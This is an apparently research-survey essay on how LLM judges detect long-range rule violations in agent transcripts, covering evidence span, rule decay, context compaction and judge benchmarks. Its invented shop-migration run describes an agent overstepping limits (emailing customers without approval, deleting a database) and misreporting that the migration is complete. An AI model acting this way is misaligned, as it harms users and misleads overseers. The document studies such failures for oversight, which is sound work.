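# Detecting long-range dependency violations in long agent trajectories

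## Agent transcripts, their judges, and what makes an error long-range

A long-range dependency violation is an error in an AI agent's work that a reader can detect only by comparing two distant steps in the record. For example, the agent may break a rule the user set at the start, act against something a tool reported much earlier, or undo its own repair. Each action can look sensible on its own. The reader is often another language model, because most developers don't have time to check long agent runs by hand.

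### Agents, transcripts and judges

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools (a command line, a database, a mail program) and reading their results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term harness for the software around the model, which processes inputs, manages the tool calls and returns results. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together. The transcript, also called a trace or trajectory, is the full record of one attempt, including the instructions, the model's reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the final reply. The outcome is the state of the world when the run stops, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

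Researchers divide trajectories into steps differently. Here, a step means one thought, the action that follows it and the resulting observation. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of command-line coding agents, similarly counts one turn, with one piece of reasoning and one action, as a step. The instructions to judges in *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating risky steps, number every message from zero, so a tool call and its result take two numbers. Under that numbering, a run of 60 steps would have about 120 messages, and the distance between any two events would roughly double.

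Logs also differ in what they keep. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. Its logs record the agents' outputs but omit much of their input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 184 cases in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably locate the failure from the outputs alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, stores the full input of every step as well as its output and tool logs. Full inputs matter for long-range errors because a log that omits the opening instructions cannot be used to show that a later action broke them.

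A judge is a language model that reads a trajectory and answers a question about it. The main reason to use one is that human labelling is expensive. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the Who&When runs, nearly half an hour per run, and marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls manual tracing prohibitively expensive once trajectories run to dozens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI's developer tools include an automated alternative, a grader that annotates whole traces to help show where the agent did well or made mistakes.

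Evaluating an agent run involves determining whether it failed, at which step it went wrong, and what kind of error it was. Automatic tests can often determine failure from the outcome alone, but identifying the step and the kind of error requires reading the transcript. In *HINTBench*, a single prompt gives the judge a list of five kinds of constraint and requires it to report every violation with the number of the agent message where it occurs. Zhang and colleagues asked judges to identify the responsible agent and the step, and tried three ways of showing the log. One judge received the whole log at once, another read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, and a third repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error until a single step remained. The best method identified the correct step only 14.2% of the time.

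Raw catch rates can also overstate how good a judge is, because a judge that flags every run misses no faulty ones. Paired discrimination is a fairer score. Testers make each faulty run by copying a correct run, its clean parent, and inserting one error. The score is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it also flags.

### An invented run of sixty steps

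The following run is invented, but its length is ordinary. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), coding runs from an open-weight model averaged 61.2 steps.

A small online shop asks an agent to move its database to a new server. In the opening message, at step 1, the user tells the agent not to email customers until the user has approved the text. At step 12, the agent queries the old server and the tool reports that backups are off. At step 18, the agent corrects the time zone in a configuration file, which would have put the wrong hour on every order. At step 23, it types a command with an option that does not exist, gets an error message in the same step, and retypes the command correctly. At step 39, after confusion over an unrelated setting, it restores the configuration file from a template, which brings back the wrong time zone.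 At step 44, it deletes the old database, and its reasoning mentions a backup that it believes exists. At step 52, it emails all customers about the move. By then, the user has not approved any text and nobody has turned backups on. At step 60, the agent reports that the migration is complete.

The new server runs, so a test that only checks whether the shop's website responds will pass this run. A judge asked to find the first mistake, meaning the earliest step that an annotator would mark as wrong, should answer step 23. That answer is correct, but it names the only harmless error and leaves out three worse ones: the email, the deletion and the lost fix. The choice of question can therefore leave long-range violations unreported, however well the judge reads the transcript.

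### The evidence span

What sets the wrong flag apart from the other errors is how much of the transcript a reader needs in order to show it. Call a set of steps sufficient for an error if those steps, read together, are enough to show that the error happened. The evidence span is the number of steps between the first and the last member of such a set, and where several sets would do, the closest-knit one counts. With $S$ running over the sufficient sets for an error $e$:

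$$\text{span}(e) = \min_{S}\,(\max S - \min S)$$

For the four errors of the invented run this gives:

| What the agent does | Step | Steps that show the error | Evidence span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails customers without approval | 52 | 1 and 52 | 51 |
| Deletes the old database, believing a backup exists | 44 | 12 and 44 | 32 |
| Restores the template and loses the time-zone fix | 39 | 18 and 39 | 21 |
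| Types a wrong flag | 23 | 23 | 0 |

The wrong flag is a local mistake, an error visible in one step or a few adjacent steps. The other three are long-range violations. The boundary between the two classes isn't sharp, and an error with a span of 4 or 5 steps could belong to either, so it is better to report the span than to argue over the label.

Because the formula takes a minimum, repeating a rule can shorten an error's span. Suppose the user writes again at step 50 to remind the agent that customers must not get an email before the text is approved, and the agent sends the email at step 52. Steps 50 and 52 are now enough to show the error, so the span falls from 51 to 2. The error is just as bad (arguably worse, since the agent had a fresh reminder), but a reader has less work to do to catch it. The span therefore depends on the transcript as well as the error. A harness that repeats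 the user's rules every ten steps would give many rule-breaking errors short spans, whatever the agent does.

The span also understates the judge's work. Steps 1 and 52 prove a violation only if the rule still held at step 52. If the user had approved a text at step 30, the email would have been fine. Likewise, the tool report from step 12 makes the deletion at step 44 an error only if nobody turned backups on in the meantime. A constraint, meaning a rule on how the agent may do the task, stays in force until someone lifts it, and a report about a file or database holds until that file or database changes. A careful judge has to find the two distant steps and then check that nothing between them cancels the conflict. The span measures the distance between the two steps but not the work of this second check, although a longer span usually means more intervening steps to rule out.

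A judge looking for local mistakes in a 60-step run can check each step alone or compare it with the next, which takes 59 comparisons. A judge looking for long-range errors might have to compare every step with every other, which takes $60 \times 59 / 2 = 1{,}770$ comparisons. At 200 steps, this rises to $200 \times 199 / 2 = 19{,}900$, about eleven times as many for a run just over three times as long. These figures are upper limits. Most pairs of steps are unrelated, and a judge that lists the user's rules at the start and checks each action against them needs far fewer comparisons. Still, this growth shows why a method that works on short runs may not work on long ones.

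Two steps are not always enough to show an error. If the shop had also capped spending on the move at 500 dollars, and the agent had bought services for 150 dollars each at steps 9, 21, 33 and 47, the total would be 600 dollars, though any three of the purchases would come to only 450. Showing the overspending therefore takes five steps, the cap from step 1 and all four purchases, with a span of 46. The sensible way to find it is to keep a running total rather than search the roughly 5.5 million ways to pick five steps out of sixty. A judge that looks only for pairs of conflicting steps would pass this run, because no pair in it conflicts.

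The evidence span is a working definition, since the literature has no agreed one and related papers use different criteria. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark, builds its long-context cases from two episodes. The earlier one sets up some reusable state, such as a permission, and the risky moment in the later one depends on that state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which studies how to identify which of an agent's actions earned the final reward, uses "temporal distance" for early decisions whose consequences appear many turns later. Zhao and colleagues come closer by distinguishing self-revealing failures, which are visible in the agent's behaviour, from specification-relative failures, which a reader can recognise only against the requirement that the agent violated. Their distinction is based on what a reader has to know and doesn't specify how far back in the transcript that information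 lies.

### Long transcripts, late errors and late symptoms

Whether an error is long-range depends on its span, not on the length of the transcript. A 500-step transcript can be full of mistyped flags, each with a span of 0, and a 20-step transcript can contain a rule at step 1 and its violation at step 19. Longer transcripts allow longer spans, but they also give a judge more to read, so a judge's poor performance on them does not show that the distance between pieces of evidence is the cause.

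An error's position in the run is also distinct from its span. The email at step 52 is a late error with a long span, but with the reminder at step 50 it is a late error with a short span. Position does limit span when only earlier steps can expose the error, so an error at step 5 cannot have a span greater than 4. Long-range violations will therefore tend to occur late in a run, and a judge that reads the ends of runs carelessly would seem to have trouble with distance even if distance had no effect on its accuracy.

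The hardest confusion to clear up concerns an early error whose symptom appears late, because here the literature does speak of distance, and measures it. Most of that work hunts for the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues gave the definition that later papers took over. Write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if trajectory $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Take a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$ of a failed run. Put a correct action in its place, leave everything before it unchanged, and adjust the later actions so that they follow correctly; the result is a modified trajectory $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

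$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0,$$

that is, if the repair would have turned the failure into a success. Where several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Suppose the shop calls the invented run a failure because the new copy of the database turns out to be incomplete and the old one is gone. If the agent had kept the old database at step 44, the run would have succeeded, so step 44 is the natural candidate for the decisive error. The email at step 52 plainly broke the rule, but it is not a decisive error, because correcting it would not bring the data back. If the shop cares only whether the website responds, the run did not fail and contains no decisive error. Whether an error is decisive therefore depends on the outcome that someone chose to check, and this is true of both long-range violations and local mistakes.

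Small differences in the wording of the test change which step counts as decisive. Taken literally, the clause about adjusting later actions to make them correct would make even the wrong flag at step 23 decisive, because if that flag were fixed and everything afterwards went correctly, the deletion would never happen. The Who&When annotators cannot have worked that way, since they looked for the most severe mistakes, those that led directly to the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, restate the test so that the run simply continues from the corrected step, which fits the intention better. But if the lost time-zone fix and the deleted database would each make the run fail, no single correction can prevent the failure. *FALAT* (2026) handles such cases by looking for a decisive step set, the smallest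 set of steps whose correction is enough to recover the expected outcome, here steps 39 and 44. Such failures are not rare; Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of 95 failed runs.

Chen, Wang and colleagues use a different principle. They attribute a failure to the step where it became inevitable, which excludes a mistake that a later component was supposed to catch. Suppose the lost time zone is enough on its own to make the run fail, and a checking module that is supposed to review the configuration file approves it at step 57. The decisive step is 39 under the Who&When test and 57 under the TraceElephant rule. Both answers are defensible, because step 39 shows a developer where the damage began and step 57 shows which safeguard to fix. But a judge that gives one answer will score zero for this run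 on a benchmark that uses the other.

Shen and colleagues find the decisive step by experiment. They restart the agent many times from successive points in a failed run and estimate its probability of success from each point. The decisive step is the one where that probability drops most. This method depends on what the agent would usually do next, whereas Zhang and colleagues ask what would happen if someone corrected the mistake. Judges looking for the first mistake seldom pick the same step. Across 47 failed coding runs, 7 of 188 answers from four judges matched the decisive step.

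The decisive error can come many steps before its visible effect. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed command-line runs, using labels that a model drafted and human annotators finalized. The median decisive error came at step 7. Half of the runs were past recovery by about step 12, judging by what the agent did afterward. Half had shown an outward sign of trouble by about step 16. Wang and colleagues measured the distance from the origin of the fault, which they define as the earliest deviation that led to the failure, to the step where the run ended or the failing output was issued as final. On 88 Who&When runs, the median distance was 5.5 steps, the mean 17.9 and the maximum 126. A language model annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have no figures for its agreement with human annotators. As a partial check, they compared their origins with the human decisive-step labels. The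 two coincided in 40 runs, and the origin came earlier in 37 and later in 11.

These distances run from a cause to its effect, unlike the evidence span. The two differ widely in an agent run that Wang and colleagues retell from a public collection. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was, fetch the code and start a server. It sent the question to a different colleague, though the message was addressed to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The wrong recipient is visible in the step with the message, so the evidence span is 0 or close to it, but the effect lasted until the run ended with nothing done. In the invented run, by contrast, the email does its harm as soon as it is sent at step 52, so cause and symptom share a step, while the evidence lies 51 steps apart. A judge could be very good at tracing failures back to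 their origins and still miss the email, because nothing after it looks wrong.

### Attribution distance

Attribution distance is also called "long-range", but it is a different measure from the span. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,351 trajectories from three sets of agent safety tests. For each trajectory, they chose a behaviour to explain and used a language model to help mark the one earlier component that was the behaviour's root cause. A component is a message, a reasoning step, a retrieved memory, or a tool call together with its result. The attribution distance is the number of positions between the root cause and the behaviour.

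The distances are short, with averages between 2.41 and 3.93 components and medians between 1 and 3 across the benchmark's six subsets. The longest single distance is 23. Chen, Sun and colleagues call a case long-range if the distance is at least 2, meaning that at least one component stands in between. Longer trajectories do not necessarily have longer distances. The median distance is 1 in the subset with the longest trajectories (unsafe actions, with a mean of 21.69 components) and 3 in the subset with the shortest (ordinary task actions, with a mean of 6.58), probably because the root cause in the latter tends to be the user's request at the top.

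Results were worse at greater distances. One of their two baseline methods removes each component in turn and measures how much less likely the behaviour becomes. For unsafe actions, it ranked the true cause first in 85% of cases at distance 1 and in 37% at distance 2 or more. The rankings are computed from a model's probabilities, not from the verdict of a judge that reads the transcript. Part of the drop may come from the number of candidates, since there are necessarily more components to choose from when the cause is further back.

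Attribution distance measures how far an agent's action is from its cause, whether or not the action is an error. Well over half of the benchmark's cases are proper task actions and justified refusals. The evidence span covers what a reader needs to show that an action was wrong. Suppose that at step 51 of the invented run, a tool returns a migration checklist whose last line tells the operator to notify customers, and this line prompts the agent to send the email. The attribution distance is then 1, but the evidence span is still 51 because the proof that the email was forbidden is at the other end of the transcript. Results on attribution distances of two to four components are therefore little evidence of how a judge would handle evidence spans of thirty or fifty steps.

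## Constraints stated early and broken late

The email at step 52 of the invented run is an error only if the rule from step 1 still applied. Users lift, narrow and replace rules while an agent works, so a judge has to work out which rules were in force when the agent took each action, which can be harder than reading the action itself.

### When a constraint is in force

Whether a constraint applies to an action depends on who set it, what it covers, when it ends and what replaces it. In the shop example, the user set the email rule. It covers emails to customers, so a message to the hosting company falls outside it. When the user approves the text, the rule ends and a narrower one replaces it, under which the agent may send only the approved text.

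In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) give a working definition of a persistent constraint in conversations. It stays active across turns, a reader can separate it from the immediate task, at every turn some reply can satisfy it, and it binds only until the user updates or revokes it. An instruction to recommend only Spanish restaurants for the rest of the search is a persistent constraint, while a request to find a Spanish restaurant is a single task. If the user later allows French restaurants when there are no Spanish ones, that message updates the constraint.

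This definition assumes that the user has final authority over the rules, which isn't always true. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) gave agents a policy file whose rules no later user instruction could override. A judge therefore needs to know who may lift a rule as well as who set it. If the agent opens a web page at step 40 containing the sentence "customer emails no longer need approval", the email rule still applies, because the web page has no authority over it.

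For a prohibition, let $s$ be the step at which the rule starts and $r$ the step at which someone with authority lifts or replaces it, with $r = \infty$ if nobody does. Let $A$ be the set of actions it forbids. The action $a_t$ at step $t$ is a breach if

$$a_t \in A \quad\text{and}\quad s < t < r.$$

In the shop example, $s = 1$, $t = 52$ and $r = \infty$. A judge has to read the steps in between to confirm $r$.

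### What shows a breach

The evidence that a judge needs depends on the kind of constraint. The table recasts the email rule in four forms.

| Kind | The email rule in that form | What shows a breach | Evidence span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No email to customers until the user approves the text | Rule at step 1, email at step 52, no approval in between | 51 |
| Requirement | The user must get a copy of any customer email within five steps | Rule at step 1, email at step 52, no copy in steps 53 to 57 | 56 |
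| Running total | No customer may get more than two emails about the move | Rule at step 1, emails at steps 20, 35 and 52 | 51 |
| Rule changed midway | At step 30, the user replaces the approval rule with a ban on all customer emails | New rule at step 30, email at step 52, no later change | 22 |

A judge can quote the step where an agent breaks a prohibition, but an agent breaks a requirement by failing to act, so the judge has to read the whole period in which it should have acted. The agent hasn't broken the requirement until that period ends. At step 54, for example, the agent in the second row still has time to send the copy.

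Limits on a running total are easy to confuse with limits on a single action. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests agents with rules that include a ban on purchases above 100 dollars, and Zhu and Yuan describe a model that recommended 349-dollar headphones eight turns after the user had ruled out anything above 50. A single purchase or recommendation can break either rule, so both are prohibitions that contain a number. A cap on total spending is different because several purchases can break it together even if none would alone, and the total can later fall. Suppose the shop's agent exceeds its 500-dollar budget at step 47 and gets a 150-dollar refund at step 50. Whether that run contains a breach depends on whether the cap applied throughout or only to the final bill, and the user may never have said which.

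Changed rules are the hardest kind, since a change often replaces only part of the earlier instructions. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose goals change midway, includes such partial changes. If a user first asks for the cheapest option and later sets a condition under which one other requirement changes, the preference for the cheapest option still applies. A test case in *TurnFlow* (2026) involves an anniversary dinner with several guest restrictions, two of which later stop applying. An agent that keeps applying all of them also makes an error, although it breaks no current rule. In the shop, the matching failure would be an agent that gets its text approved at step 30 and never sends the email. A judge that overlooks the approval would pass this run and flag one that correctly sends the email.

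### Three hard cases

Suppose that at step 30 the user asks for a list of unpaid invoices and adds, in passing, "feel free to let customers know whenever it suits." The user has the authority to lift the email rule, and the remark is clearly about customer emails. But it covers only when to send them, and the rule was about the text. Some readers will take the remark as a waiver, and others will assume that the user still expects to see a draft. In terms of the definition, they disagree about whether $r$ is 30 or $\infty$, and the definition alone can't settle this. A judge should quote the remark beside the email and report the ambiguity. It could also fault the agent for not asking, since the agent can't recall an email after customers receive it.

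The case is easier to settle when the user approved a different text from the one the agent sent. Suppose the agent shows a draft at step 29, the user approves it at step 30, and the agent sends a version with a new moving date at step 52. The email is a breach because the user approved only the draft. A judge that only searches for the word "approved" will find it and pass the run. To catch the breach, the judge has to compare the draft at step 29 with the email at step 52, which makes four relevant steps instead of two. Most users would not mind if the agent corrected a spelling mistake after approval, so anyone who builds a test from such cases should decide beforehand how much the text may change after approval.

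Rules can also conflict. Suppose the operator requires a notice to customers 24 hours before any downtime, the downtime starts one day after step 52, and the user has not answered the agent's request for approval. The agent breaks the user's rule if it sends the email without approval, and the operator's if it doesn't send it. If the agent can postpone the downtime, it can follow both rules, so sending the email is an ordinary violation. If it can't, the judge needs to know which rule ranks higher and whether the agent told anyone about the conflict.

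Published tests mostly leave out such conflicts. Zhu and Yuan use a definition that includes only constraints that some reply can satisfy at every turn. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a household planning benchmark, excludes contradictory preferences, such as disliking both quiet and noisy places. Even compatible constraints seem to interfere with each other, though the evidence is limited. When Zhu and Yuan gave seven models two compatible constraints at once, the models kept both in 26 of 34 replies, and one model accounted for five of the eight failures.

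### Prohibitions that weaken with depth

An agent can break an early rule while the rule's text is still in its context. Gamage measured this on 12 models from eight providers, in 4,416 runs of a scripted debugging task. At turn 2, the model reads a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three are requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five are prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The user then keeps telling the model to continue, and asks for a detailed incident report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. A program checks the report against all eight rules by matching text, so the scores do not depend on a judge.

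In Mistral Large 3, compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 73% of reports at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. In Qwen 3.5, it fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25. Both models included the incident number in every report. Each figure is based on 30 runs.

The data show strong decay in one or two prohibitions in some models, which is narrower than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Only four of the 12 models have results for each rule. Gemma 4 31B kept all eight rules in these runs, and Nemotron's compliance with the bullet-point rule moved between 43% and 77% without a steady trend. The three affected models kept the other prohibitions in at least 87% of runs at every depth, except that Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. Requirements did not always persist either. Qwen was supposed to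 end every reply with an audit tag but did so in at most 47% of runs at any depth.

The amount of text may be a better measure than depth. Some runs included descriptions of 20 extra cloud tools, which add about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) to the input. Across the study, the amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. Gamage attributes the decay to the policy file getting a shrinking share of the model's attention. The decay could also occur because a reply without bullet points contains no reminder of the ban, whereas each reply with the incident number gives the model a fresh example to copy. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also tested only formatting rules, so it doesn't show whether a ban on revealing passwords, for example, would weaken at the same rate.

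Under either explanation, a judge who reads one step at a time can miss a broken prohibition. At turn 13, all of Mistral's reports contained the incident number, but 63% of them broke the rule against bullet points. A judge can see the incident number whenever the agent includes it, but a prohibition leaves no trace until the agent breaks it, and even then the step may look normal. Suppose the shop also requires a ticket number in every outgoing email, and the email at step 52 has one. A judge reading that step sees a polite message with the correct ticket number and no trace of the approval rule. The correct ticket number may even make the judge more confident. Averaging over all rules also hides the problem, since a reply that follows seven of eight rules scores 87.5% even if only the eighth mattered.

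### Rules lost when the harness shortens the context

Long runs eventually produce more text than a model can take in or its operator wants to pay for. Many harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces the older part of the transcript with a short summary. Chen built the ConstraintRot benchmark to test whether agents still follow earlier rules after compaction. Each scenario states a rule, adds a long stretch of harmless work, and then makes a request whose natural completion breaks the rule. A program checks the agent's final tool call for a violation, such as an email recipient outside the company's domain. Five of the nine tasks concern company policies, such as the email restriction and the purchase limit. The other four concern safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

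None of the seven models broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Nearly all of the increase came from company policies, where violations rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for safety norms. The shop's email rule is vulnerable in the same way as company policies, since a model couldn't learn from its training that this particular user wants to see the text first.

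Agents broke the rule because the summary had dropped it. Three language-model judges checked 81 compacted runs and found that agents broke the rule in 40% of runs when the summary had dropped it, and never when the summary had kept it. Chen then edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when it was missing from the summary and never when it was restored. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% of runs when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

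Violation rates also depended on how heavily the harness compresses and where the rule appears. When Chen cut the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness keeps intact, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's standing instruction. Chen deliberately made compaction aggressive, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

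Kimi K2.5 appears in both studies. In Gamage's runs without the extra tools, it broke at least one of the eight rules in 3% of runs at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, with the policy file still in its context. In Chen's runs, its violation rate rose from zero to 59% after a single compaction. The rules and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that deleting a rule leads to more violations than leaving it in place beneath later text.

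A rule still applies after compaction deletes it, because the user never lifted it. If the harness compacts the shop's transcript at step 45 and the summary leaves out the email rule, the email at step 52 is still a breach, though the harness is now as much at fault as the model. The judge can show this only if it reads the original transcript. If the log keeps only the compacted version, the judge can't see the rule from step 1 either, and the email looks like a sensible courtesy.

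### Rules that the agent can still recite

Loss of the rule cannot explain every violation. Zhu and Yuan ran conversations without tools in which the user states one persistent constraint and later messages make it inconvenient, for instance by inviting long answers after the user has asked for exactly three bullet points. Seven models each faced 125 tests at depths between 3 and 12 turns, and they satisfied both the constraint and the current request in 62.4% to 100% of their tests. The average hardly changed with depth, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. In a small extension to 50 turns, however, GPT-5.4 dropped from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50.

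For each of the 79 failures, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model in the copy to restate its constraints. It did so correctly in 70 cases (88.6%). Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of the failures, and the share is 84.4% without them. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, DriftBench, that measures the same pattern under the name "knows-but-violates". The exact share should be treated with some caution because, in a follow-up by Zhu and Yuan with ten tests per model, Gemini-3.1-Pro failed to restate the constraint in all ten, although it had done so correctly in 43 of its 47 earlier failures.

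A judge should therefore not treat an agent's mention of a rule as evidence of compliance. If the shop's agent writes at step 51 that customer emails need the user's approval and sends the email at step 52 anyway, it still violates the rule, and the evidence span drops to 1. If it writes the same sentence at step 20, a judge skimming for signs of care may wrongly credit it with following the rule.

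Models also keep following rules that the user has withdrawn. *StateWise* (2026) cites a study in which the rate of this failure in a small model rose from 1% to 40% as the number of constraints grew. In its own experiments, training Llama models to obey constraints made them more likely to keep following withdrawn ones. Stronger models with a single rule to track do much better. In a test by Zhu and Yuan in which the user changed or revoked a rule, only one of 35 replies followed the old rule.

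*SEQUOR* (2026) tests models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which constraints accumulate or replace one another. Resetting the constraints partway through brought models back to their initial performance, but accuracy then fell faster than before.

### Whether a list of constraints helps the agent

An obvious remedy for agents losing track of rules is to show them an up-to-date list at every turn. *AdaPlanBench*, by Liu and colleagues, tests this on 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. The agent proposes a plan without knowing the constraints. Whenever a plan breaks any, a simulated user reveals the ones it broke, and the agent tries again. World constraints rule out objects ("there is no iron at home"), and user constraints express preferences (the user worries about tools that produce high heat). To succeed, the final plan must satisfy every constraint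 and score well with language-model judges on feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. The best of ten models, GPT-5, succeeded on 67.75% of tasks.

Agents repeatedly broke constraints that they already knew about. Averaged over the ten models, agents made 0.295 repeat violations of world constraints per task and 0.503 of user constraints. Liu and colleagues suggest that user constraints are harder because one preference can exclude many tools. This probably also makes violations harder to judge, since it is easy to see that a plan uses an iron, but deciding whether a hair dryer counts as a high-heat tool requires inference.

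When Liu and colleagues added the list of known constraints to the input at every turn, the share of tasks that ended with a plan satisfying the constraints rose by roughly 5% to 15%. Overall success rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested. They take this as evidence that tracking constraints solves only part of the problem, which is true of household planning as a whole. But overall success also depends on whether the plan would work, so the first figure is more relevant to rule-breaking, and it shows that the list helped. The runs averaged only four to seven turns, so they provide little evidence about rules that an agent must remember for fifty steps.

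An outdated list can also do harm. In the test with changed and revoked rules, Zhu and Yuan inserted an outdated list of active constraints into the conversation, and the share of replies that followed the old rule rose from 2.9% to 74.3%. With a corrected list, the share was zero. A judge working from an outdated list would presumably also enforce a rule the user had already lifted.

### What judges do with broken constraints

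The studies so far measure agents, but *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of trajectories. The two trajectories in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The pairs cover refusing unsafe requests, handling tasks for which no suitable tool exists, recovering from tool errors, and complex planning. The benchmark further divides the planning pairs by difficulty and by whether the user speaks once or several times, which makes seven groups in all.

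Most of the trajectories (70%) are ordinary agent runs. The rest were deliberately altered. Some alterations drop or swap a constraint, such as a budget or deadline, or make the agent's text follow an outdated one. A panel of language models chose the preferred trajectory in each pair. Two people independently judged a sample of 291 pairs and agreed well. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety refusals.

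Qwen-Plus was the best judge, averaging 69.96% over the seven groups. It also scored highest, at 68.77%, on the hard planning tasks with several user turns, which most resemble the changed-rule cases above. GPT-5 scored 45.82% on those tasks. The group has only 73 pairs, so chance alone can move a score by about 11 points in either direction, and GPT-5's result is indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-5 was the best judge on safety refusals, at 84.80%. Most of these judges are models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

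Two of the benchmark's most relevant findings are plausible descriptions of how judges fail, but neither comes with a failure rate. Wang, Hu and colleagues report, from reading the judges' mistakes, that weak judges often favour a trajectory that completes the original request over one that follows the user's later change. Suppose the shop's user cancels the customer email at step 30. One agent sends a well-written email at step 52 anyway, and another sends nothing. A judge with this weakness would prefer the first agent because that agent completed the original request. The second finding is that judges often let a safety violation at the end of a long run pass if many harmless turns came before it. There are only 51 safety pairs, and half of their trajectories have four turns or fewer, so this observation must come from a small number of long cases.

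The table shows measured accuracy by number of turns, averaged separately for the language-model judges and for scalar reward models, which are trained to score each trajectory on its own.

| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The language-model judges did best on trajectories of intermediate length, and better on those with more than 30 turns than on the shortest ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that performance degrades sharply on long trajectories. That claim is based on token counts, with several judges falling below chance on inputs over 32,000 tokens. The longest single trajectory has 29,622 tokens, so only pairs of unusually long trajectories can exceed 32,000, and the drop can reflect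 only a few cases. The comparison by turn count is also unreliable, because the mix of tasks changes with length. Tasks without a suitable tool average 2.2 turns and make up much of the shortest group, while hard planning tasks with several user turns average 20.9. Neither measure records how far apart a rule and its violation are, so the benchmark cannot show whether judges do worse as that distance grows.

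Judges can do well when they are told which rule to check. To score replies, Zhu and Yuan gave a language-model judge the active constraint along with each reply. On 80 replies, its verdicts agreed with the human annotators' consensus, with a kappa of 0.91 for persona constraints and 0.84 for logical rules. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Plan-RewardBench, but the result suggests that recognising a breach is easier than working out which rules apply.

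## Tool results contradicted many steps later

A tool result can become outdated without anyone announcing it, unlike a rule, which holds until someone lifts it. In the invented run, a tool reported at step 12 that backups were off. To fault the deletion at step 44, a judge has to confirm that this report was still the best available information.

### The latest valid result

A state contradiction occurs when a later thought, action or reply assumes a value that conflicts with the latest valid tool result. Let $x$ be one item of tool state, such as the backup setting, and let $u_t(x)$ be the value that the agent assumes at step $t$. Let $\ell$ be the last step before $t$ with a valid result for $x$, and let $v_\ell(x)$ be the value it reports. The agent contradicts the tool state if

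$$u_t(x) \neq v_\ell(x), \qquad \ell = \max\{\, i < t : \text{step } i \text{ has a valid result for } x \,\}.$$

A result is valid at step $t$ if the call succeeded, it concerned the right object, and the value has not changed or expired since. If the agent checks the backup setting again at step 35 and the connection times out, the result from step 12 remains valid because a timeout returns no value. The step 12 result also remains valid if the agent queries the new server by mistake and learns that backups are on there, because that answer is about a different machine.

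Mishandling a failed call is often a local mistake. *FALAT* classifies ignoring a tool error, or carrying on from an empty result, as a local inconsistency between what the agent did and what it saw. But if the agent writes at step 44 that it "confirmed the backup earlier", a judge has to go back to step 35 to find that the check failed.

Outdated tool results remain in the transcript and can mislead a judge that searches it. *PACMI* (2026), a method for managing agents' saved memories, addresses the problem that an outdated memory can still be highly relevant to a question, so a search by relevance will return it. An outdated result may also still be correct about the past. If backups were off at step 12, a result that reported this remains true of step 12 even if they are on by step 30. Two conflicting tool results may therefore both have been right when the tool returned them, whereas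 a conflict between two statements in an ordinary document usually means that one is wrong.

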